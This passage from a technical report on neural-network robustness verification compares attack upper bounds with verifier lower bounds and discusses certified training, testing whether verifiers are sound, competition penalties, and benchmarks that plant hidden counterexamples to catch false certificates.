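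SDP-CROWN makes this correction in every layer. It takes the lines' slopes from ordinary bound propagation and derives a better constant term using semidefinite programming theory. This adds one tunable number per layer, whereas a conventional semidefinite relaxation adds about n² for a layer of n neurons.

The table shows verified accuracy on the first 200 test images. The splitting-methods column gives the best result from β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The Lipschitz column gives the result of a very simple method. It multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a perturbation, then checks whether a perturbation stretched by that much could change the prediction.

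| Network | PGD bound | SDP-CROWN | Best splitting method | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 54.0 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 29.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 84.5 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 77.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 84.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 55.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 3.0 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 47.0 | 42.5 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 52.5 | 43.5 | 18.0 | 33.0 |
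| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 50.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6.0 | 47.5 |

On eight of the nine networks, multiplying a few numbers together beats the methods that lead the ℓ∞ benchmark. The comparison somewhat favours this simple method, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network so that its layers stretch perturbations very little. CNN-A and CNN-B therefore have different weights from the similarly named networks in the previous table. But the splitting methods weren't simply misapplied, since the solver that generates the cuts for GCP-CROWN and BICCOS received the true ℓ2 constraint.

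The MLP is the only network on which SDP-CROWN does worse than a splitting method. It is also small enough for the full semidefinite relaxation that Chiu and Zhang published earlier, which certifies 53% of the images, one point below the PGD bound. SDP-CROWN's gap on the MLP is 43 images, at least 41 of which are robust. The full relaxation takes too long on the larger networks, so it is unknown whether SDP-CROWN's gaps there have the same cause.

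### Comparing margins instead of counts

A certified count uses only the sign of each lower bound, so a verifier that fails by a little gets the same score as one that fails by a lot. Plots of the margin show the size of the failure. Chiu and colleagues took the first ten correctly classified images and the nine wrong classes for each, which gives 90 minimisation problems. They averaged each verifier's lower bound over these problems at a range of radii, and plotted the average margin that PGD found on the same axes.

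The true average minimum lies between a verifier's curve and the PGD curve. The radius at which each curve crosses zero roughly indicates how large a perturbation the method can handle. The comparison matters only where the PGD curve is positive. SDP-CROWN's curve stays closest to PGD's on all three plotted networks. The curve for α-CROWN, which is CROWN with tuned slopes and no splitting, drops quickly, and fastest on the largest network.

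However, an average can be positive while many of the individual bounds are negative, and ten images is a small sample. Wang and colleagues instead plotted one point per image, with PGD's upper bound on one axis and the verifier's lower bound on the other. A point on the diagonal means that the two bounds are equal, so the minimum is known exactly. On two adversarially trained networks, β-CROWN's point was closer to the diagonal than SDP-FO's for each of 100 random images. β-CROWN took 3 minutes per image, while SDP-FO took 178.

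### V/U as a score

Papers usually report V/N, the certified share of all N test images. This ratio depends on both the strength of the verifier and the quality of the network. Dividing V by U instead excludes the images known to be impossible for a sound verifier to certify.

V/N and V/U can rank the same results in opposite orders. BICCOS scores higher on CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv than on CNN-A-Adv by V/N (54.5% versus 49.0%) but lower by V/U (84% versus 98%). V/U gives the fairer comparison here because any verifier could certify at most two more images on CNN-A-Adv.

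V/U also has a precise meaning. The ideal score would be V/R, the share of robust images that the verifier certifies, and since R is at most U,

V/U ≤ V/R.

A V/U of 98% therefore guarantees that the verifier certifies at least 98% of the robust images. A low V/U is only weak evidence of a poor verifier, because a weak attack also lowers the ratio. For example, OptC2V's V/U on ConvBig rose from 93% with the 2020 PGD bound to 96% with the 2021 bound, although the verifier had not changed.

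When several verifiers run on one network, V/U ranks them exactly as V does, because they all share the same U. The ratio makes a difference only when someone compares or averages results across networks, but then it also depends on how easy each network is to certify, which often reflects how the network was trained. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, Wang and colleagues report 24.1% for plain CROWN against a PGD bound of 24.8%, a V/U of 97%. β-CROWN is a much stronger verifier, but its V/U on MNIST 6×100 is only 83%. CROWN's V/U on that same MNIST network is 19%.

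When U is small, each certificate changes V/U a lot. In the 2021 competition set, where U is 27, one more certificate raises the ratio by almost four percentage points.

V/U also doesn't measure the share of inputs that are certified, which a user of the network may care about most. On the residual network, β-CROWN reaches the PGD bound, so its V/U is 100%, but three quarters of the test images still have no certificate. No sound verifier can exceed that bound, so certifying more images would require a different network.

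## How a network's training changes the gap

Changing the network can alter the gap as much as changing the verifier. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, measured U with AutoAttack and ran α,β-CROWN on both. The teacher network in each pair was trained on attacked images. The student was trained to match the teacher's predictions on attacked images and also to keep a verifier's bound tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, U was 41.99% for the teacher and 36.69% for the student. The verifier certified 35.84% of the images for the student, but none of the first ten for the teacher, given 1,000 seconds per image.

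Ten images is a small sample, but the result was the same for all five teachers. One was an MNIST network with a U of 98.97% at ε = 0.1, so the attack probably failed on nearly all of its ten images.

### Training against the verifier's bound

Certified training puts the verifier's lower bound into the training loss. Gowal and colleagues use interval propagation to compute worst-case scores for each training image. Their loss combines the cross-entropy of these scores with the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. They start training with the ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually increase ε and the weight on the worst-case term. When they skipped the gradual increase in ε on MNIST, no network got above 11.35% accuracy.

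The toy network from the background section shows what this loss does. Let two of its numbers be adjustable:

h(t) = 0.6 − w·ReLU(t − b) + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5),

with w = 1 and b = 0 at the start. Over the ball from −1 to 1, interval propagation takes the first ReLU at its maximum and the second at zero, so its bound is

L = 0.6 − w(1 − b).

L is −0.4 at the start, although the true minimum is 0.1. To raise L, training must reduce w or increase b. One gradient step of size 0.25 gives w = 0.75 and b = 0.25, which raises L to 0.04 and certifies the instance. The instance was already robust, so R stays the same, but V rises from 0 to 1.

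Increasing b also moves the first ReLU's bend towards the edge of the ball. At b = 1 the ReLU outputs zero everywhere in the ball. It is then stable, and no verifier needs to relax it or split on it. Even before that point, the triangle relaxation becomes tighter. For a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle's upper side exceeds the true output by at most

−lu/(u − l).

For a range from −1 to 1 this is 0.5, and for a range from −1.8 to 0.2 it is 0.18. Smaller weights help too, because they narrow the ranges that every later layer receives. Training that removes unstable ReLUs also helps branch and bound, because each one removed halves the maximum number of cases.

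Training with L usually lowers ordinary accuracy. In the toy network, the second ReLU safely offsets the first, but L doesn't depend on it, so training weakens the first anyway. A network trained this way can make less use of neurons that offset one another. Gowal and colleagues found that their networks had very sparse filters in the first layer, and suggest that the method strongly limits a network's capacity.

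Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing its predictions. Relusplitter, a benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition, turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. For example, on inputs from −1 to 1, the stable ReLU(x + 2) equals 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has two unstable ReLUs. This can't change R, but it may lower V. The gap therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

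### Early results with certified training

Gowal and colleagues ran PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts on complete test sets. They printed the PGD error beside a verified error from a mixed-integer solver, which had ten minutes per image. Subtracting the errors from 100% gives U and V:

| Dataset and ε | Training | Accuracy | U | V | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 99.35% | 0.37% | – | – |
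| MNIST, 0.3 | On attacked images | 99.30% | 96.27% | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Linear relaxation | 86.48% | 73.84% | 73.08% | 0.76 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval bounds | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 83.34% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | On attacked images | 79.67% | 24.05% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear relaxation | 28.97% | 21.86% | 20.79% | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval bounds | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% | 2.73 |

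The linear-relaxation rows use an earlier certified-training method by Wong and colleagues. A dash means that the solver could not prove anything useful in the time allowed, so the PGD result is the only known limit. For example, a better verifier might certify anywhere from 0% to 24.05% of the test set for the CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images.

Training against interval bounds made even interval propagation, the loosest method in this report, an effective verifier. On the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, interval propagation alone certifies 31.56% of the images, within half a point of the solver's 32.04%. The difference is larger at ε = 2/255, where interval propagation certifies 44.12% and the solver certifies 50.02%.

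Earlier in 2018, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second network to help compute the bound. Their verifier adds a term for each layer, with adjustable multipliers, that equals zero for any values the classifier can actually compute. Any multipliers therefore give a valid bound, as any non-negative β does in β-CROWN. The second network learns to choose multipliers that tighten the bound for each image, while the classifier learns to keep the resulting bound small.

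On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, PGD found errors on 67.28% of the images for the certified network, and the verifier proved an error of at most 73.33%. U is therefore 32.72%, V is 26.67% and the gap is 6.05 points. A network with the same architecture trained on attacked images had almost the same U, 31.92%, but a V of zero, so nearly all of the difference between the two gaps comes from V. The certified network's higher V came with lower accuracy, 48.64% against 61.00%.

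When Dvijotham and colleagues trained on the bound without the ordinary loss, the gap shrank to 3.11 points and accuracy fell to 40.62%. U hardly changed, at 32.32%.

### Binarized networks

Training can also change how many adversarial examples PGD misses. This is easiest to see when a complete verifier determines whether each image is robust, because V then equals R and the whole gap comes from missed examples.

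Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, achieved this for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. A logic solver can handle such a network exactly, without rounding error. They trained one small MNIST architecture on images attacked at ε = 0.1 and again at ε = 0.3, then tested both networks at three values of ε:

| Test ε | U, trained at 0.1 | R, trained at 0.1 | U, trained at 0.3 | R, trained at 0.3 |
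|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.47% | 89.29% | 91.74% | 90.24% |
| 0.2 | 86.22% | 66.49% | 87.43% | 82.14% |
| 0.3 | 70.68% | 25.45% | 80.70% | 66.42% |

(The solver timed out on about one image in 10,000 for the first network at ε = 0.3, so that R could be 0.01 points higher.)

At every test ε, the gap is narrower for the network trained with larger perturbations. At ε = 0.3, it is 14 points, compared with 45 for the other network. At ε = 0.1, the network trained with larger perturbations has the lower U but the higher R, so ranking the networks by U puts them in the wrong order.

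The gap can widen or narrow when the test ε grows along with the training ε. For MNIST networks tested at their own training ε, it widens from 4.18 points at 0.1 to 14.28 at 0.3. For the small architecture on CIFAR-10, tested the same way, it narrows from 7.57 points at 2/255 to 5.67 at 8/255.

PGD works poorly here because a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has a zero gradient almost everywhere. The attack has to use the slope of a smooth curve instead, and the choice of curve also affects training, because the network learns from the images PGD produces. On a larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, Jia and Rinard raised R from 11.13% to 20.08% by adjusting the curve during training. U rose only from 22.79% to 24.69%, so PGD alone would have shown less than two points of the nine-point gain in R. When they also trained on counterexamples that the verifier found for images where PGD had found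 none, R rose to 22.55%.

PGD can also overestimate the robustness of ordinary ReLU networks. Xiao and colleagues, whose results Jia and Rinard use for comparison, penalised unstable ReLUs during training. On one of their small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, 92.05% of images survived PGD, while an exact solver certified 80.68% and timed out on 1.02%. At least 10.35 points of the 11.37-point gap are therefore non-robust images that PGD missed, and a better verifier could close at most the other 1.02 points.

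### Certified training in 2026

Current methods usually combine certified training with training on attacked images. MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, minimises

α × (interval-bound loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacked images).

The weight α affects U and V differently. Melis and colleagues varied the corresponding weight in their method from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy and U rose as the weight fell. V also rose at first, but then dropped sharply.

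Training methods can also rank differently by U than by V. In a CIFAR-10 comparison at 2/255 with the same teacher and verifier, the method by Melis and colleagues had a U of 68.38% and a V of 65.20%. CC-DIST, which matches the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions, had a higher U (69.97%) and a much lower V (59.80%). CC-DIST's gap is more than three times as wide, and it isn't clear from these figures which network is more robust. Certified training can also nearly eliminate the gap on an easy task. For the MNIST student at ε = 0.1, U is 98.55% and V is 98.53%, a difference of two images in 10,000.

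In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) warn against comparing methods by single networks like these, because every method can produce networks with different trade-offs between accuracy and V. They searched these trade-offs automatically for four methods and often found better settings than the published ones. They also found that tuning on the test set, a common practice, inflates results.

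Their results show little progress at larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original interval training is still among the best methods for users who prioritise ordinary accuracy. The best V for ReLU networks in the papers discussed here has risen from 32.04% in 2018 to 35.84% in 2026. At 2/255 it has risen much more, from 53.89% to 66.04%.

Even networks trained for certification can be hard to verify completely. Kaulen trained six with MTL-IBP for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy, certified share and timeouts. The last column below adds the timeouts to V:

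| Network | Accuracy | V | Timeouts | Upper limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

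The upper limit assumes that every image without a certificate or a timeout was either misclassified or had a counterexample. The competition report doesn't list those images separately, but a complete verifier that finishes should leave no other outcome. On this assumption, the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 is robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of the images. The narrower network's range, 66.04% to 72.62%, lies inside that one, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower V.

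The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone took about 400 hours of computation without showing whether any of those inputs were robust. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10. They argue that certified training should aim for networks that take little computation to verify. The competition benchmark is instead meant to measure progress in verifiers, so 36 of its 60 instances took at least 100 seconds or timed out.

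### Small gaps on poor networks

A small gap does not by itself show that a network is good, because the gap is also small when U and V are both low. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the 2018 table has a gap of zero at 8/255 because PGD succeeds on every image, so a sound verifier can certify none of them.

The two certified networks in that table show the same problem in a less extreme form. The network trained with the linear relaxation has a smaller gap than the interval-trained network (1.07 points against 2.73) and a higher V/U (95% against 92%). But it misclassifies 71% of the images before any attack, and its accuracy, U and V are all lower.

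A classifier that always outputs "cat" has no gap between U and V. No perturbation can change its output, so every image of a cat is robust and easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images show cats, U and V are both 10% for any ε.

The gap also needs to be compared with U. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to train a network on a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255, U was 9.12% and V was 6.13%, so the three-point gap covered about a third of the images that survived PGD. This network classified 15.96% of the unperturbed images correctly. A network trained on attacked images classified 48.48% correctly and had a U of 29.97%, but it had no useful certified result, so its true robustness could be far better than the first network's or worse.

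## Using attacks to catch unsound verifiers

A verifier can also certify instances that are not robust, and a valid adversarial example for a certified instance exposes the bug. Even tools based on sound mathematics have such bugs, because errors can enter when the mathematics is implemented in code. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) presents a testing tool that exposed two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify, all established verifiers. The verifiers' developers had confirmed two of the five bugs and fixed one by the time the paper appeared.

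### Comparing the lists, not the totals

The inequality V ≤ U is a weak test when applied to totals. On the 6×100 MNIST network, 842 of the first 1,000 test images survive PGD. If a verifier certified 441 images and PGD had successfully attacked ten of them, ten certificates would be false, but V would still be far below U. Even a verifier that certified all 158 images that did not survive PGD, on top of 441 robust ones, would reach a total of only 599, still below 842.

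The test has to compare the list of certified images with the list of successfully attacked images. If the verifier is sound, no image is on both lists, so a single shared image proves that there is a bug.

This works only if the verifier's proof code runs on the attacked images, and two common shortcuts prevent that. Many verifiers run PGD first and report a violation as soon as it succeeds, so their proof code never runs on the images that could reveal it to be unsound. A tester has to switch that attack off. Benchmark designers also often remove attacked images to save time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team kept some in its CIFAR-100 benchmark for the annual competition to help identify unsound results, and around 18% of the instances there have adversarial examples.

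Two verifiers can also test each other. If one certifies an instance and the other reports a counterexample, running the network on that point shows which tool is at fault. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses this rule to find wrong answers, then shrinks the network for as long as the wrong answer persists, because bugs are easier to trace in a small network. If the counterexample is invalid, DelBugV treats the other verifier's answer as correct. However, an invalid counterexample does not prove that the instance is robust, since a tool may find a real violation and then write the wrong point to its output file.

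### Checking the range of each neuron

To reach its answer, a verifier computes a range of values for many of the neurons, and a tester can check these ranges too. The tester runs the network on sample points from the ball and compares each neuron's value with its range. A value outside the range proves that the range is wrong. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes this check.

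The toy network from the background section shows what the check adds. Its margin is

h(t) = 0.6 − ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5),

with t between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a bug cuts that range to 0 to 0.8. Interval propagation then gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the verifier doesn't certify the instance. There is no certificate to refute, and no attack could refute one anyway, because the instance is robust. But at t = 0.9 the first ReLU outputs 0.9, which is outside the computed range. The check has found the bug and the neuron where it occurs.

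Whether this check finds an error still depends on the samples. If the faulty range ended at 0.99, only 0.5% of the ball would reveal the error. Instead of sampling at random, a tester could use PGD to maximize or minimize the neuron's value rather than the margin. In branch and bound, each range applies to only one case, so the tester must use samples from that case. If a bug makes the verifier drop a case, the check can miss it, because the ranges in the remaining cases can all be correct.

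Another approach checks the bounding rules before anyone uses them. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing these rules and an automatic check that they are sound. To test the check, the researchers inserted errors into the rules of existing verifiers, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or a neuron's lower bound with its upper bound. The check detected unsound rules for every type of operation, usually in less than a second for basic operations. It applies to the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, so it could miss a mistake in a verifier's separate code for the same rule.

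### Penalties in the competition

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct certificate or a valid counterexample, nothing for an unsettled instance, and −150 for an incorrect answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give the same scoring for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must prove it with a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network.

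The penalty discourages guessing, but only up to a point. Let q be the probability that the organisers mark an "unsat" answer as incorrect. Guessing "unsat" pays on average if

10(1 − q) − 150q > 0,

which means q < 1/16. What matters for q is whether somebody finds a counterexample. If one exists but nobody finds it, the false certificate earns 10 points.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track in 2026:

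| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

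The safeNLP set contains 1,080 instances about classifying sentences. Vibecheck, one of the five tools without penalties, settled 3,108 instances and finished second. Its developers built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

These counts combine two kinds of error. A false certificate makes a verifier unsound, but a reported violation with a missing or invalid counterexample does not.

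Agate's errors are mainly of the second kind. Its developer told the organisers that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples had produced invalid ones. The results fit this explanation, because none of Agate's counterexamples passed the check, while 254 of its certificates counted as correct. But the bug may not explain all the errors. On a power systems benchmark, Agate received 15 penalties, although α,β-CROWN certified all but seven of the instances. If those certificates are right, Agate reported at least eight violations that do not exist.

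The cause of NeuralSAT's errors is less clear. α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP instance, certifying 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. NeuralSAT correctly certified 390, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties were on robust instances and at least 58 were on instances with real counterexamples. NeuralSAT either certified these instances falsely or gave invalid counterexamples for them, and Ladner and colleagues do not say which. The errors reduced its score to zero on both benchmarks where they occurred. If it had left the 94 penalized instances unanswered, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

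SobolBox scored well despite being unsound. The organisers counted 204 of its "unsat" answers as correct, although none of them is a proof. On the image-generation benchmark, it received credit for nine "unsat" answers, while α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, could certify only eight instances, so SobolBox earned points for at least one instance that α,β-CROWN could not prove.

### When no attack succeeds

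In 2023, the competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers that use self-attention to relate different parts of an image. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark to be difficult by removing instances that a simple CROWN-like method could certify and those on which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps.

Marabou reported all of the remaining instances as verified. Zhou and colleagues recount that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Comparing its results with those of the other tools could not have revealed the error, since no participant had found a counterexample to any of these instances.

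Something similar happened with the vision-transformer benchmark in 2026. ACT certified all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN certified 123 and Vibecheck 111. Again, no tool found a counterexample, and ACT received full marks. Because the best total on each benchmark counts as 100, ACT's result also lowered α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, ACT certified 35 instances and α,β-CROWN 127.

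The resemblance to 2023 is a good reason to check ACT's 200 certificates, starting with the 77 or more that α,β-CROWN could not confirm. Nobody has shown that the 200 are false, and ACT may have a method that suits one architecture. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal soundness problems, because they removed most instances with adversarial examples.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

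Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers where attacks fail. They trained networks to contain counterexamples in places they chose in advance, and kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Because they know these counterexamples exist, they can recognise a false certificate without an attack or another verifier.

The inputs consist of random numbers between −1 and 1, each labelled at random with one of two classes, so the networks don't do anything useful. For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 inputs with non-overlapping balls of radius ε = 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the balls they planted a counterexample close to a corner by moving every input number up or down at random by 98% to 100% of ε. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume that every instance is non-robust.

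Training then has to make the network wrong at the planted points and right everywhere else in the balls. The first part of the loss handles the planted points. With two classes, its value at a planted point x is in effect

max(0, h(x) + 0.01),

where h is the margin. This pushes the margin down to −0.01 and then stops. Ordinary cross-entropy would keep pushing, which makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

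The second part trains the network on attacked inputs, using PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. Correcting the network at one attacked point often made it wrong again at earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the points from the last 300 rounds together. With both this 300-round window and the limit on the margin, the average number of the ten planted counterexamples that stayed hidden ranged from 5.8 to 10 across four convolutional networks. Without the limit on the margin, the averages were between 0 and 1.2. When the window was cut to ten rounds, none stayed hidden.

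After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each instance with PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps) and with AutoAttack. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, spread unevenly over 26 networks. One network had none left, and two had only one each.

On these 206 instances, U is 206 and R is zero. Five million gradient steps per instance failed to reveal that any of them was non-robust. We can infer little from this about how often PGD misses counterexamples in ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to defeat it.

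The counterexamples are hard to find partly because they occupy very thin regions. Zhou and colleagues used PGD on two networks to search for the correctly classified point nearest to each counterexample. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.00026 in a convolutional network with ε = 0.5, and 0.00073 in a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. An attack gives only an upper bound on such a distance, so the true values may be smaller.

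### The false certificates

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark, including two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on neurons and once on inputs. The table shows the number of false certificates on the five networks that produced any:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN (neurons / inputs) | NeuralSAT (neurons / inputs) | Marabou 2023 |
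|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates, but neither could run on the vision transformers.

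The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average of the values inside. auto_LiRPA assumed that the window's width (the kernel size) equalled the distance it moves each time (the stride). When they differed, the library gave wrong bounds without warning.

A row of four pixels shows how that can matter. With a window of two pixels and a stride of one, the three averages add up to

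p₁/2 + p₂ + p₃ + p₄/2,

which can fall by 3ε when each pixel changes by up to ε. With a stride of two, there are only two averages, and their sum can fall by at most 2ε. If the margin is this sum minus a constant, and equals 2.5ε at the original input, a verifier that assumes the wrong stride will certify an instance that isn't robust.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on all ten false certificates when splitting on neurons. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is correct. The shared library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix.

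The cause of Marabou's errors is unconfirmed, but its developers suspect the connection to the quadratic-programming part of Gurobi, a commercial solver. Marabou 2023 also certified every transformer instance that had no planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified none of them. Zhou and colleagues think those certificates are probably unsound too.

### How large a bug has to be

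SoundnessBench catches some bugs much more easily than others. Zhou and colleagues measured this by adding artificial bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and testing them on four convolutional networks. One bug shrank ε and every range inside the network by a chosen fraction. The first false certificate appeared when that fraction was between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. A second bug made the verifiers discard new branch-and-bound cases at random, and no false certificate appeared until they discarded at least 38% of them.

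Zhou and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the benchmark works, but the figures also show that a bug making every range 20% too narrow would have gone unnoticed on all four networks. The networks are probably so hard to verify that even a moderately faulty verifier can't finish a proof in 100 seconds. The planted points don't prevent detection, because shrinking ε by more than 2% leaves them outside the ball.

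The hidden counterexamples also stay hidden only until someone finds a better attack. The 2026 competition used a newer version of SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed, with 60 instances on two larger networks. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found no counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. α,β-CROWN still lost first place on this benchmark to Vibecheck because of a single error, scoring 440 points to Vibecheck's 530.

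### Logic puzzles with known answers

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, contains both robust and non-robust instances whose answers are known in advance. Each instance encodes a logic puzzle as a ReLU network. A puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and a solution is a choice of values that makes every clause true. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and encoded each so that a counterexample is a solution to the puzzle.

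The encoding needs one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable. One way to build it represents true as 1 and false as 0, and gives the clause above the neuron

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

This equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

That is not enough by itself, because an input of 0.5 for every variable would also set all the clause neurons to zero. The second output rules this out by adding up, for each variable,

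ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it has to be a real solution.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly in 2026. SuperSimple has 14 penalties here, for which Ladner and colleagues give no cause. In the construction above, every counterexample meets both conditions exactly, with nothing to spare, so rounding error is one possibility.

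A perfect result on SAT ReLU covers only a small part of a verifier's code. All the benchmark's networks are fully connected with one hidden layer, so they could not have exposed the average-pooling bug. NeuralSAT passed this test but received 94 penalties for wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues say that future competitions may use such known answers as the ground truth for scoring. A verifier could then lose points for a false certificate even if no competitor found a counterexample.

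### Certificates that come with a proof

These tests can show that a verifier is unsound, but not that a particular certificate is correct. A proof that a separate program can check would show that. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier that produces such proofs.

Splitting the ball at t = 0 was enough to certify the toy network, and the case t ≥ 0 gives an example of a checkable proof. Let b be the second ReLU's output. The margin in this case is then 0.6 − t + 2b. A ReLU's output is never below zero or below its input, so b ≥ 0 and b ≥ t − 0.5. Adding these gives 2b ≥ t − 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − t + t − 0.5 = 0.1.

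The verifier does the hard part, which is finding the split and deciding how many times to add each inequality. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball, that each inequality holds for a ReLU, and that the sums are correct. The checker can be a short program, and its result doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof or whether the search code has bugs.

Proof size can be a problem, because every final case needs its own entry and a search like β-CROWN's can produce hundreds of thousands of branches. The checker must also interpret the network correctly. If it had the same average pooling error as auto_LiRPA, it could approve a valid proof about the wrong network.

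Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to a specific verifier and so can't test most of the others. This fairly describes the 2022 work, but more tools could adopt the approach. Ladner and colleagues cite further work from 2025 and 2026, including a paper by NeuralSAT's developers. They also name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Estimates that never were certificates

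Some robustness scores look like certificates but come with no guarantee. A well-known example is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018 to estimate the distance within which an input has no adversarial example. If the margin is h at the original input and its slope never exceeds K in the surrounding ball, the prediction can't change within a distance of h/K. This bound is sound, but K is hard to compute for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it by measuring the slope at random points and fitting a distribution from extreme-value theory to the largest values.

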